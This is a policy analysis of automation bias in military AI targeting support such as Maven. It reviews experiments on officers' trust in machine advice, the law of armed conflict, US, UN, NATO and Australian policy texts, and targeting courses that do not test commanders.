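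These preferences are sensible, but they do not show how an officer would treat a particular recommendation. The descriptions stated the technology's precision and the resulting deaths, which a commander deciding on a strike cannot know in advance. One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from strike systems with no human to hold accountable. But in the fuel depot example, software that was right about 95 per cent of all sites was wrong about nearly three-quarters of the sites it marked, so an officer who insisted on high accuracy could still misjudge how far to trust each alert.

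Officers may also support a technology they distrust. In the same month, Lushenko gave each war-college officer one of five scenarios and asked about trust and support. The officers supported AI for battlefield decisions under machine oversight more than they trusted it (Lushenko, 2023, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*). Lushenko suggests they may feel obliged to accept the kind of warfare their services are planning. If so, a sceptical answer on a questionnaire is weak evidence that an officer would reject a bad recommendation, especially one that superiors expected them to accept.

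### The claim that people accept 60 to 80 per cent of wrong advice

In the defence literature, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat give a much higher figure. They write in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (2026) that people in high-stakes operational settings accept automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even when the recommendations are demonstrably wrong. They attach one footnote to this claim and do not name an experiment, task or group of people in the sentence itself.

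The wording does not make clear whether people accept 60 to 80 per cent of all recommendations or of wrong ones. A share of all recommendations would be a poor measure of automation bias, because accepting only 70 per cent from a system that is right 95 per cent of the time could even be a sign of algorithm aversion. If the figure covers only wrong recommendations, it is several times higher than the West Point cadets' rate and more than three times the young civilians'.

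Some experiments have produced numbers in this range. UC Merced's *Study* (2024) describes simulated life-or-death decisions in which about two-thirds of people changed their minds when a robot disagreed with them, though researchers had told them that its abilities were limited and it might be wrong. Because the robot's advice was random, some of the changes were improvements, so the two-thirds figure is not the rate at which people accepted wrong advice. There is also no evidence that Brittain-Hale and Soldaat took their figure from this work. In a flight-simulator study published by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in 1992, three-quarters of crews with an automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with a quarter of crews with a paper one.

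Other professionals have done much better. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, and found that in 7 per cent of cases the experts abandoned an initially correct estimate after receiving wrong AI advice. Rates of automation bias evidently depend on the task, on how easily people can check the advice and on whether they have already formed a view. The evidence does not support 60 to 80 per cent as a general rate, so the figure is not a sound basis for predicting how commanders will behave.

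### Untested groups and conditions

None of these experiments tested how a senior commander deciding whether to approve a target responds to wrong advice. The cadets were about 23 and not yet commissioned. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the test with non-commissioned officers and with mid- and late-career officers. Experience could help commanders recognize wrong advice, because they may have seen faulty targeting data before, but it could also make them more likely to accept it, because senior officers spend years learning to rely on their staff's work.

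The participants also worked alone, whereas several people handle a targeting recommendation before the commander sees it. Kahn and colleagues propose laboratory experiments with teams. Military exercises could provide another setting. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, describe a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system built courses of action, which military planners normally do. The Army has also tried generative AI in planning and command exercises, but Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, call the technology's true effect on human thinking and decision-making "unexplored".

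The West Point experiment could not measure omission errors. When no advice arrived, participants had no chance to revise their answers, so the experiment could not show whether getting no advice made them less careful. At Minab, some staff reportedly expected Maven to warn them about old intelligence. Testing for that kind of mistake would require a system that normally gives alerts but sometimes fails to.

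The experiments also did not test the effects of fatigue. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish the survey, while a targeting staff may work through the night for weeks. The limits of 7 and 10 seconds put people under time pressure, which is a different strain from fatigue. Rosbach and colleagues found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent among the pathologists but seemed to make its effects worse. Lushenko acknowledges that the war-college survey did not reproduce the sleep loss and anxiety of a crisis.

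The AI in the aircraft task was also wrong about half the time, far more often than any system a force would knowingly field. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Cadets who resisted bad advice in a short experiment might be easier to mislead after six months with software that had rarely been wrong.

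Finally, a wrong answer in these experiments harmed nobody. Real stakes might make officers check more carefully, but the most serious decisions in war can also be the most urgent, as they were aboard the *Vincennes*. Researchers cannot ethically recreate that pressure in full. Armed forces could use their own records to compare the recommendations officers accepted and rejected with what later proved to be at the target. The public figures on Maven include only the number of strikes.

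## What law, policy and doctrine require of the commander

Before a force can test how its commanders handle machine advice, it has to decide what it expects of them. Law, policy and doctrine might set those expectations. A text could serve as the basis for a test only if it covered decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons, named automation bias, required training against it, and included a standard that an individual commander could fail.

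### The duty to verify a target

The broadest rule comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. However, *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*, by the legal researcher Natali Gbele (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), also treats the duty as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

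"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances of the attack, given the information, time and equipment available. A commander with a month to plan a strike on a fuel depot must do more to verify the target than one facing a missile launcher that is about to drive away. The treaty does not list checks that would always satisfy the duty.

This duty applies whatever tools the staff use, including decision support. Gbele argues that it requires a commander to assess the reliability of the AI system as well as the evidence about the target. In Gbele's view, adding a human at the end of a process that an unvalidated system has shaped is not enough to meet the duty. Gbele gives automation bias as one reason, because an officer who trusts the output too much will not examine the underlying intelligence.

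Gbele proposes a reading of an old rule, and a court might read it more narrowly. The proposal also raises a practical problem, because a commander in phase four of the targeting cycle cannot validate a computer-vision model. But the commander can ask whether anybody has tested the model on this kind of target, and what the staff checked without it. At Minab, according to the press reports Gbele cites, intelligence officers were supposed to consult recent satellite imagery when a target record was old. Such imagery of the school existed, so the check was probably feasible.

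### The reasonable commander

Lawyers usually judge a commander's decision by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. One origin of this test is the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops laid waste to northern Norway in 1944 because he wrongly believed that Soviet forces were about to follow. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him on other charges but acquitted him of the one over this destruction, because it judged his decision on the situation as it had appeared to him.

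An honest mistake does not always excuse a commander, however. In the 2003 case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia judged whether an attack was disproportionate by asking what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, making reasonable use of the information available. A commander who ignored evidence within easy reach could fail this test. The test resembles the second condition for automation bias, that contrary evidence was within the person's reach in the time available.

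The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows how lenient the test can be. A committee that advised the same tribunal's prosecutor reported in 2000 that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence. But it advised against charging senior leaders over the embassy, because another agency had given them the wrong information. It also thought that a few failures did not prove precautions inadequate if they had worked in a very high percentage of cases, though it did not specify the percentage.

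A commander can be found at fault under the law, but only after a strike and on the facts of that strike. The law sets no pass mark for training. Additional Protocol I (1977) requires commanders to make sure their subordinates know the law, but its drafters had no reason to mention training in the use of AI.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The main American policy on autonomy, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is narrower in scope than the law. The Department of Defense first issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current version, from 2023, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems and requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

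Maven recommends targets to people who then choose a separate weapon, so it falls largely outside the directive. The phrase about human judgement also does not specify how much judgement is appropriate or how to tell whether a commander has exercised it.

The directive contains something like a test, but mainly for equipment. Breaking Defense describes a full-page flowchart of go/no-go decisions that officials working on new weapons must follow, and a weapons programme can fail at any of them. The directive also requires the services to certify that operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons have been trained, and to teach operators and commanders what a weapon's autonomy can and cannot do. The certification does not apply to an officer who approves a Maven target list, because that officer is not operating such a weapon.

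On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, it gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but as of early December the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would bring software such as Maven under the directive without a separate policy on decision support.

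Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reports that the memorandum also gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to develop a curriculum on what AI can and cannot do. The curriculum could cover automation bias. But at West Point, background in AI did not predict which cadets followed wrong advice, so a course that only explains the technology might not change how commanders use it.

NSPM-11 holds commanders at every level personally accountable. Small Wars Journal connects that accountability to the memorandum's rules against censorship, ideological bias and unauthorised surveillance, none of which concerns how far a commander should trust a recommendation. The journal's staff also found no dedicated mechanism for enforcing the rules. They read the memorandum as a shift from caution to speed, and suggest that the new directive might relax its requirements for non-lethal or lower-risk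 uses.

The second effort is the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill, which would make the Pentagon extend the directive to AI that supports, recommends or "materially" influences decisions on the use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* lists the activities the bill would cover, including target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to attack. These activities make up most of what Maven does. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research institute, calls the extension a "big change".

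Clark points out that a conventional planning staff has built-in checks because its members have different expertise, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI system weighed the same factors. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, also favours congressional oversight but worries that legislators will be slow to loosen restrictions as the technology improves.

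Congress was still working on the annual bill in early December, and the committee's text has no force unless the final law includes it. Even then, it would only require guidelines. The Pentagon could comply by issuing rules for testing software and keeping records, without setting any standard for the officer who reads the output.

### The unpublished targeting doctrine

Bloomberg reported in June that the Pentagon had approved a new version of the doctrine that governs the targeting cycle in April 2026, without publishing it. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarises that report. Under the existing procedures, a human operator starts each action. The new doctrine envisages systems in which AI could start some steps while a human supervises.

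A representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Bloomberg that the revision took several years and drew on lessons from operations. A defence official said that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders keep control of each engagement.

That assurance concerns the final decision, but the change could also affect the commander's earlier work. If software decides by itself to open a folder on a suspected depot, request new imagery and propose a weapon, an officer who used to ask for each step must now notice when the software takes one it should not have taken or skips one that was needed. Parasuraman and Manzey found that this kind of monitoring suffers when a person has several other things to do. The doctrine may therefore make omission errors more likely unless it also specifies what the supervisor must check.

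The doctrine may well set a requirement for commanders, since Bloomberg's account covers only part of the document. But because it is unpublished, neither the public nor most allied officers can check, so it can guide American training but cannot serve as a published standard.

### The 2023 Political Declaration

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy comes closest to stating the right duty, but it is not binding. The United States launched it in 2023, and nearly 60 countries, including Britain and Australia, had endorsed it by October 2024. It applies to military AI in general, including decision support.

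Under one of its provisions, which Kahn and colleagues quote, states should train people "who use or approve the use of military AI capabilities". The training should teach them enough about a system's capabilities and limits to make judgements that fit the context and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". The word "approve" extends the provision beyond the analyst at the screen to the commander who signs the target list.

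The provision therefore identifies who needs training and why, but not what a trained person should be able to do. A government could meet it with an hour's lecture or a month of exercises, and the text gives no basis for showing that the lecture was too little. The Declaration also uses only "should" for this training, and it has no body to check whether states have provided it.

### The United Nations text on autonomous weapons

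Diplomats in Geneva have spent more than ten years discussing rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. The 18 December 2025 version of the government experts' draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), asks states to take measures "to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". It also asks them to train operators and the chain of command to understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations.

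The draft treats training and automation bias as separate recommendations, so a state could respond to the first by handing out a manual and to the second by redesigning a screen. Its scope is a bigger limitation, because it covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". The text applies when a commander authorises a drone to search an area and choose its own targets, but not when the same commander approves 50 targets that Maven has recommended.

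The wording changed again in September 2026, when the chair presented a revised draft. The United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records him telling delegates that one paragraph now aimed to ensure that something could be understood, because actual understanding "is difficult to ensure". He had a point, since a government cannot guarantee that an officer understands. But it can test the officer's understanding, and the revised wording no longer gives it a reason to do so. Human Rights Watch noted that the September text still referred to preventing and mitigating bias, and urged states to keep that reference.

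The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. This rule would depend less on the operator's judgement. The paper gives the example of a civilian bus that is a lawful target while it carries soldiers. A weapon that attacks the bus after it goes back to carrying civilians will kill civilians, whereas a tank does not change in this way. The July draft had dropped such a limit, and the ICRC asked states to restore it.

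The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, as their chair told a later United Nations meeting. Turkey joined the consensus, but its delegate had put on record earlier that day, according to a United Nations transcript, that the report's references to human judgement and control "do not establish new legal standards" beyond existing law. Turkey also opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty.

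The convention's review conference in November had to decide what to do with the report. Farge (2026) reported in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. Brazil and six other countries had proposed starting negotiations on such rules. Because the convention works by consensus, any one member can block an agreement. On 21 November the members agreed to two more years of talks on a possible accord but did not commit to making it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

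Farge adds that some observers and former military officials think states should consider negotiating outside the convention. A treaty made that way could go further, but the major arms producers might not join. Either way, the present scope would exclude officers who approve recommendations from decision-support software.

### NATO's principles

NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. They apply to AI in defence generally, including decision support. They call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and for clear human responsibility. NATO also promises to minimise unintended bias, but this principle concerns the development and use of AI applications and their data sets, and does not mention people who trust a sound system too much.

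The international texts and the American directive compare as follows.

| Text | Covers decision support? | Names automation bias? | Requires training? | Could a commander fail against it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Yes | No | Yes, in the law | Only after a strike |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Largely not | No | Yes, for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | No individual pass mark |
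| Political Declaration (2023) | Yes | Yes | Recommends it | No |
| UN draft (December 2025) | No | Yes | Recommends it | No |
| NATO principles | Yes | No | No | No |

### The Australian argument

In an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, an Australian officer argues most clearly that something is missing. It describes a commander who receives a strike recommendation at 2.47 am and has 90 seconds to authorise it. An ally supplied the AI model, and the ally's intelligence staff, whom the commander has never met, spent 16 hours building the case. The screen shows a confidence score of 0.94. The commander asks the legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?"

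Australia has ratified Additional Protocol I and the United States has not, so an Australian commander must comply with the treaty even when using an American tool. As the fuel depot example showed, a commander who does not know what a score of 0.94 measures also cannot tell how much checking it justifies.

Australia published a policy on AI in defence in March 2026. According to an article in The Cove, it requires AI to be lawful, to follow values-based principles and to have controls proportionate to the risk. It also commits the Department of Defence to legal reviews of new weapons. The author supports the policy but finds that neither it nor the Australian Defence Force's manuals on targeting and the law of armed conflict set an operational standard. In practice, the author writes, Australian commanders serving with allies work to whatever standard the ally has built into its software.

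The Cove compares this with three formulas that allies use: the American wording, the NATO wording, and the "appropriate human oversight" asked for in Joint Service Publication 936, the British Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI. An earlier British policy refers to "meaningful human control". The author regards the three formulas as "siblings" that rest on the same law and reasonable-commander test but lead to different procedures, training and records. The article ends with draft procedures for units to try.

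The claim that no published Australian doctrine gives a standard against which a commander can be trained has two parts. The first is that it remains unsettled what the law requires of a commander who has 90 seconds and a machine's recommendation. This is partly true, because the duty to verify and the reasonable-commander test both apply, but no published case shows how they would work in those conditions. The evidence is stronger for the second part, that instructors have no standard against which to assess a commander.

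Britain's ethical principles require the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs. An instructor examining a brigade commander on this would have to decide which outputs to show, how many errors to include, how long to allow and how many errors the commander could miss, because the word "appropriate" does not specify any of these. The American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and NATO's "judgment and care" do not specify them either.

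Governments choose such words because the time available for checking varies. An air defence crew with seconds to react cannot check as much as a planning staff with a month, and a fixed rule could be too strict for the crew and too lax for the staff. This is a good argument against having one rule for every strike, but a weaker one against a training standard, which can set different conditions for different tasks. A standard can test whether a commander notices an obvious warning sign without defining adequate judgment for every situation.

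American practice also shows that a force can write standards for targeting judgements that depend on context. Joint doctrine already expects the staff who estimate collateral damage to be certified, though not the commander.

The Cove argues that a force needs written procedures whichever account of Israel's Lavender system is correct. If Yuval Abraham's sources are right, Israel's procedures were inadequate for the pace of the strikes. If the army is right, they were adequate, but it cannot demonstrate this to an independent reviewer. The argument for records is sound, but a published standard could be as permissive as the rule Abraham says officers had, which was in effect to accept Lavender's list. The standard's value would depend on what it required commanders to check.

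Among published standards, the Australian claim therefore also holds for the American, British, NATO and UN texts. Forces may have stricter secret standards. The American doctrine of April 2026 might include one, and Australia is still reviewing its own doctrine. A force could train its own commanders well to a secret standard, but that would not help the Australian officer at 2.47 a.m., who needs to know what the ally's staff had to check before they sent the recommendation.

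## What current courses and exercises teach and test

Courses could teach commanders to question a machine's advice even without a written standard. The Joint Targeting School in Virginia trains American and allied personnel for targeting work, and its published syllabuses show what a student must do to pass.

### The Joint Targeting Staff Course

The Joint Targeting School's main course takes ten days and about 64 hours, including homework. Its February 2026 syllabus lists 25 one-hour lessons that follow the targeting cycle from the commander's objectives to combat assessment. Some cover the law of war, fuses, cyberspace and space, but no lesson title or objective mentions AI or automation. The school reissued the syllabus in August, five months after the war with Iran began, with the same lessons, hours and examinations.

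Nearly all the lesson objectives require students to define, describe, explain or identify something. For the lesson on phase four, in which the commander decides, students must explain the process and key decisions of the Joint Targeting Coordination Board. The two one-hour examinations, one on phases one and two and the other on phases three to six, also test "understanding of concepts and doctrinal information". On that description, a student could pass by knowing that validation is compulsory and vetting is optional, without ever having to spot a validated target that is wrong.

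The 19 hours of practical exercises come closer to the real work. Students study an enemy system, nominate targets, merge the nominations into a prioritised list and choose forces to attack them. The last exercise takes seven hours and ends with a briefing that recommends targets for the joint force commander's approval. Instructors give no answers because they want students to work together and decide from the information they have. This is good practice for a staff, but the syllabus sets no pass mark for the exercises, and students write the recommendation instead of receiving one that may be wrong.

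A syllabus that lists only titles and one-sentence objectives is limited evidence of what happens in the classroom. An instructor could spend half of the one-hour lesson on intelligence collection discussing Maven's false detections. The course sets aside five hours for guest lectures and tours, and students discuss articles that the syllabus does not name. But instructors must follow the syllabus, so whether they cover a topic it omits depends on who is teaching, and that topic is unlikely to decide whether a student passes.

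The course also trains staff rather than commanders. The Joint Targeting School admits officers from O-2 to O-6 (first lieutenant to colonel in the Army), along with warrant officers, senior enlisted personnel and civilians of equivalent grade. Generals and admirals, who usually command joint forces, rank above that range. Some may have taken the course years earlier, before Maven existed.

Staffs with less time can take a five-day version, described in the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Familiarization Course Syllabus* (2026). It keeps 19 of the 25 hours of lectures but cuts practical exercises from 19 hours to seven. It has one examination and no lesson on AI. A force that added a lesson on judging machine advice would face the same pressure on time, and would find a lecture easier to fit in than an exercise.

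### How the collateral damage course treats software

The Joint Targeting School tests practical skill more strictly when it trains the analysts who estimate civilian harm. Its *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) describes a five-day course for people whose posts require these estimates. The method has five levels. An analyst starts with a basic check of the target and its surroundings, first considers the choice of weapon at the third level, and estimates casualties at the fifth. Students work through 28 practice problems before the examinations.

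Students then have 90 minutes for a practical examination, or 105 if they use a calculator, and an hour for a written one. They must score at least 80 per cent on each. The school offers no retest, so a student who fails either examination has to repeat the whole course.

The course covers automation in one lesson, an hour's introduction to an approved program that produces the estimates. The lesson comes after both examinations, and the syllabus describes it as "not testable material or a requirement for qualification" because the schools that teach the course do not all have the same software. An analyst can therefore qualify without showing that they can recognise a wrong estimate from the program.

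Because students learn to make an estimate themselves before they see the software do it, they still have some basis for doubting a strange result. In the aircraft experiments, people who were good at the task made better use of information about how reliable the AI was. A qualified analyst is probably harder to mislead about blast effects than an officer who has only read the program's output.

That protection covers only the estimate. The targeting record at Minab listed the school as a military facility, so an analyst who accepted the record could have followed every step of the method correctly and still counted far too few civilians.

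The Joint Targeting School's weaponeering course teaches students to use software that predicts what a given weapon will do to a bridge, a bunker or a building. According to the school's *Joint Targeting Weaponeering Applications Course Syllabus* (2026), one lesson covers the program's additional features, capabilities and "short-comings". A similar lesson on Maven could cover the kinds of terrain, weather or target on which its detections are least reliable. But it is harder to notice that a weakness has affected a particular result than to know that the weakness exists.

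### How the Air Force tests the people who control air strikes

The most demanding of these systems covers joint terminal attack controllers (JTACs), who are positioned near the front and direct attacking aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Joint Terminal Attack Controller (JTAC) Training Program* (2023) distinguishes between certified, qualified and current controllers. A certified controller has graduated from an approved school with no training outstanding. A qualified controller has also completed training for the unit's own missions and passed an evaluation. A current controller has kept up the required practice since then.

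To stay current, a controller must complete a set list of practice attacks every six months. At least one must involve a real weapon release and at least one must be at night, though the night attack can sometimes be simulated. A controller who misses part of the list must make it up under supervision. After 24 months without meeting a requirement, the controller must repeat all the tasks under an instructor to regain the qualification.

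The U.S. Air Force's *Joint Terminal Attack Controller Standardization and Evaluation Program* (2023) requires controllers to pass an evaluation, separate from this practice, at least every 18 months. It begins with a closed-book test of 50 questions, with a pass mark of 80 per cent. The question bank must be large enough for four examinations with no question in common, which makes it harder to pass by relying on what a colleague remembers of the test.

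An evaluator then watches the controller run a mission, with aircraft flying or in an approved simulator, and grades up to 25 areas. A controller who fails any one area fails the evaluation. A controller also fails for compromising safety at any point or needing help to keep the mission from failing. Controllers may not take two of these evaluations in a row in a simulator.

Several of these rules would suit a test of how a commander handles machine advice. The U.S. Air Force holds controllers responsible for their assistants' procedural errors and safety violations when the controller could have prevented them. A commander who relies on analysts and software is in a comparable position. The rule on outside help is also relevant, because a staff officer who catches a bad target at the last moment prevents a wrong strike but hides the commander's failure to catch it.

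A unit's commander can also order an evaluation without notice. The evaluator tells the controller only at or after the start of normal mission preparation, so there is no time to study. Giving no notice would be valuable in a test for automation bias, because officers who have spent a week expecting wrong recommendations may check them more carefully than they would at work.

The Air Force manual uses the terms "omission" and "commission", but it defines them differently from research on automation bias. In the manual, a controller commits an error of omission by not performing a function and an error of commission by performing it improperly. Neither has to involve a machine. For example, if a controller misread a map and gave the pilot the wrong grid reference, the evaluator would record an error of commission. An existing score sheet that counts both kinds of error therefore does not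 measure automation bias.

### Who has to qualify, and how often

A separate instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, CJCSI 3505.01, covers certifying people who measure target coordinates. The table compares the courses and evaluations described above with the approval of a target list.

| Work | Who takes the test | What decides a pass | When it must be repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
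| General targeting staff work | Students on the ten-day course | Two examinations on doctrine, 80% each | No interval in the syllabus |
| Estimating collateral damage | Analysts in posts that do this work | A practical and a written examination, 80% each | No interval in the syllabus |
| Calculating weapon effects | Operations, planning and intelligence staff | One examination, 80%, and completed exercises | No interval in the syllabus |
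| Controlling air strikes | Every Air Force JTAC | A 50-question examination, 80%, and a graded mission | At least every 18 months |
| Approving a target list | Nobody, under joint doctrine's account of phase four | No test | Not applicable |

The expiry dates on the syllabuses, such as November 2028 for the collateral damage course, apply to the credit that officers earn towards a joint-duty qualification. They are not deadlines for analysts to retest. The Chairman's instruction on collateral damage, CJCSI 3160.01, may set its own renewal rules.

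The last row shows that testing requirements are uneven. A sergeant who directs one aircraft onto one target must pass a practical test every 18 months, but that doctrine requires no test for a general who approves several hundred targets at once. A regional command may impose its own requirement, possibly a secret one, on the officers to whom it delegates approval. Commanders can also volunteer for the Joint Targeting School's courses on collateral damage, combat assessment and weapon effects, which have no rank limit.

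One reason for the difference is that a collateral damage problem has a correct answer that an examiner can mark, whereas two good commanders may disagree about whether a fuel depot is worth striking. Generals also have specialists to do the technical work, and they have passed through decades of selection, though mostly before software proposed the targets. But the Air Force does not accept experience as a substitute for testing its controllers. A veteran who lets the 18 months run out loses the qualification, just as a beginner would.

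The existing qualifications also show that allies can share a standard. Eleven schools, including ones in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands and one run by NATO, teach the collateral damage course from the same material. Each may change the lesson numbers, the welcome briefing and the description of its own school, but not the lessons. The Joint Targeting School keeps the master file of examination questions and audits the American programmes.

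NATO also has a standard for strike controllers. *Allied Tactical Publication 3.3.2.2* (*ATP-3.3.2.2*, 2022) defines a JTAC as a certified and qualified person and excludes forward observers, who call for artillery fire but may not control an attacking aircraft. It even specifies whether a second pass at the same target counts as a separate practice attack. When a controller qualified under the NATO rules becomes an instructor at an American school, the U.S. Air Force counts the tasks and evaluations they have already completed.

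An Australian officer who receives a strike recommendation from an ally may be able to find out how the ally trained the person who estimated the civilian harm, but there is no equivalent qualification to show that anyone on the ally's staff knows how to check the AI.

### General education about AI

The broadest new requirement is in the Marine Corps. On 8 May 2026, Lieutenant General Benjamin Watson ordered every active and reserve Marine to take a basic course on AI by 31 December. The online course takes about 45 minutes and is required only once, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026). New recruits have 12 months after entry-level training to complete it.

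According to the order, the course covers key concepts, practical applications and ways AI can support decisions, with an emphasis on "awareness rather than technical expertise". A spokesman, Major Hector Infante, gave Task & Purpose (2026) a similar description. The course uses chatbots, not targeting software. Marine Corps Times' *Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year's end* (2026) names Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, and Marines who take the course on a personal computer can use a commercial product for the practical part.

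The order does not mention an exam. The Semper Admin Portal's online guide for Marines, *Basic AI Course (Mandatory)*, says the service tracks completion "for compliance, not credit". Commanders can therefore see how many of their Marines have finished the course, but not how many can tell a good answer from a bad one.

The course also aims to encourage the use of AI rather than to counter automation bias. The U.S. Marine Corps wants graduates to feel motivated to continue "risk-informed experimentation with AI tools to increase their operational tempo". A "risk-informed" approach could include a warning about trusting the tools too much, and 45 minutes is enough to give one. Encouraging experimentation is a reasonable start for a clerk who has never used a chatbot, but a higher tempo gives an officer approving strikes less time to check the AI's output. A course with this aim could therefore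 increase the use of AI without improving anyone's judgement of it.

The Marine Corps is preparing intermediate and advanced courses for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October. Marines who want more training now can choose from many optional courses, ranging from self-paced lessons to degrees at the Naval Postgraduate School. The Semper Admin Portal's *SI and Data Management Training* ("SI" is the guide's term for AI) summarises the September 2026 catalogue of these courses. It also covers training on Maven. Palantir's lessons are inside the software, and the Marine Corps keeps a Maven training hub, with a list of local trainers, on a classified network.

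The training given to Maven users is the most likely to cover how the program can mislead them, but it is not public. It may include exercises with false detections. A commander who receives a summary from a staff officer may not have a Maven account, and so may not get this training.

Officers get more instruction in their professional schools, starting with the AI lessons that West Point gives all its cadets. Some evidence about mid-career officers comes from two instructors at the Army's Command and General Staff School. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (Ringquist and Thompson, 2026), describes a guide to data literacy that the Center for Army Lessons Learned wrote for commanders and their staffs. The guide identifies seven biases: selection, historical, measurement, cognitive, reporting, algorithmic and automation.

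The Army has named automation bias in material meant for commanders, while the joint targeting syllabuses do not mention it. Most of the other biases on the list concern how people collect data or build a model, so an officer can look for them by questioning the analyst or the contractor. But automation bias occurs in the officer's own decision, and an officer who can define it correctly may still accept a wrong recommendation.

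Ringquist and Thompson argue that officers who habitually defer to a machine will, over years, lose the ability to judge for themselves. They draw on Aristotle's idea that people acquire practical wisdom by exercising it. The loss could happen even if the machine is usually right, because the officer gets no practice in deliberating. They also think that routinely ignoring a useful AI tool would show poor judgement. They conclude that military education must include "training against overreliance" whenever it includes training with AI.

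Their argument is philosophical and includes no measurements of lost skill, but it does suggest a weakness in one-time courses. If judgement depends on habit, an officer who took a good course in January and then approved six months of correct recommendations might be out of practice by July. The Air Force already assumes this about its strike controllers, who must repeat their practice attacks every six months.

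### What recent exercises have measured

Exercises reveal more than classrooms about how officers use AI, because participants work in teams, under time pressure and with software similar to the real thing. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps has run the best-known American series, Scarlet Dragon, since 2020 and developed much of its use of Maven there.

The corps set itself a goal of 1,000 good decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds across the whole headquarters, according to Probasco's 2024 study of the unit. Decisions to dismiss a target count as well as decisions to choose one, so the goal does not simply reward staff for approving everything. But counting dismissals does not show whether staff dismissed the right targets. A headquarters that rejected 50 good recommendations and accepted 50 bad ones could reach the same total as one that made no mistakes.

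Accuracy figures from the corps are more informative. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that people in the corps could correctly identify a tank about 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, whose rate could fall below 30 per cent in snow. A commander who knew this would have good reason to demand a human check of every detection in snow. The models have probably improved since then, so these figures may be out of date.

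These figures measure people and software separately, so they do not show how well people do after seeing Maven's answer. If analysts catch most of Maven's mistakes and it finds tanks they would have missed, together they could do better than 84 per cent. If analysts defer to it, they could do worse than they would alone. To find out, the corps would have to record what analysts thought before and after seeing Maven's answer, as the West Point researchers did with cadets.

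The US Air Force has run a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) at its battle management laboratory in Nevada. Teams of operators worked through problems such as which aircraft or weapon to send against a threat, with and without software from competing companies. The Air Force reported that in the second experiment, in 2025, the software produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and gave 30 times as many options as people working alone.

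Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said in September 2025, after a trial of AI planning tools, that not all of the tools' plans were viable. In the third DASH experiment, the Air Force reported the quality of the options as well as how quickly they were produced. It judged 97 per cent of the best software's solutions viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent for people working without the software, who took about 19 minutes.

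On those figures, an operator in the experiment would have been right to rely heavily on the best software. But the 97 per cent is the software's accuracy and doesn't show how well the operator catches its errors. Suppose two officers each receive 100 recommendations from it, three of them bad. One accepts all 100 without reading them and is right 97 times. The other reads them carefully, rejects the three bad ones and is right 100 times. Their overall accuracy differs by only three percentage points, although only the second officer caught any errors. The reported results do not include the share of bad recommendations that operators rejected.

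NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the command that would run its campaigns. NATO said the purchase had taken only six months and that the system would help combine intelligence, support targeting and speed up decisions. A force needs other evidence to know whether its officers can tell when the software is wrong.

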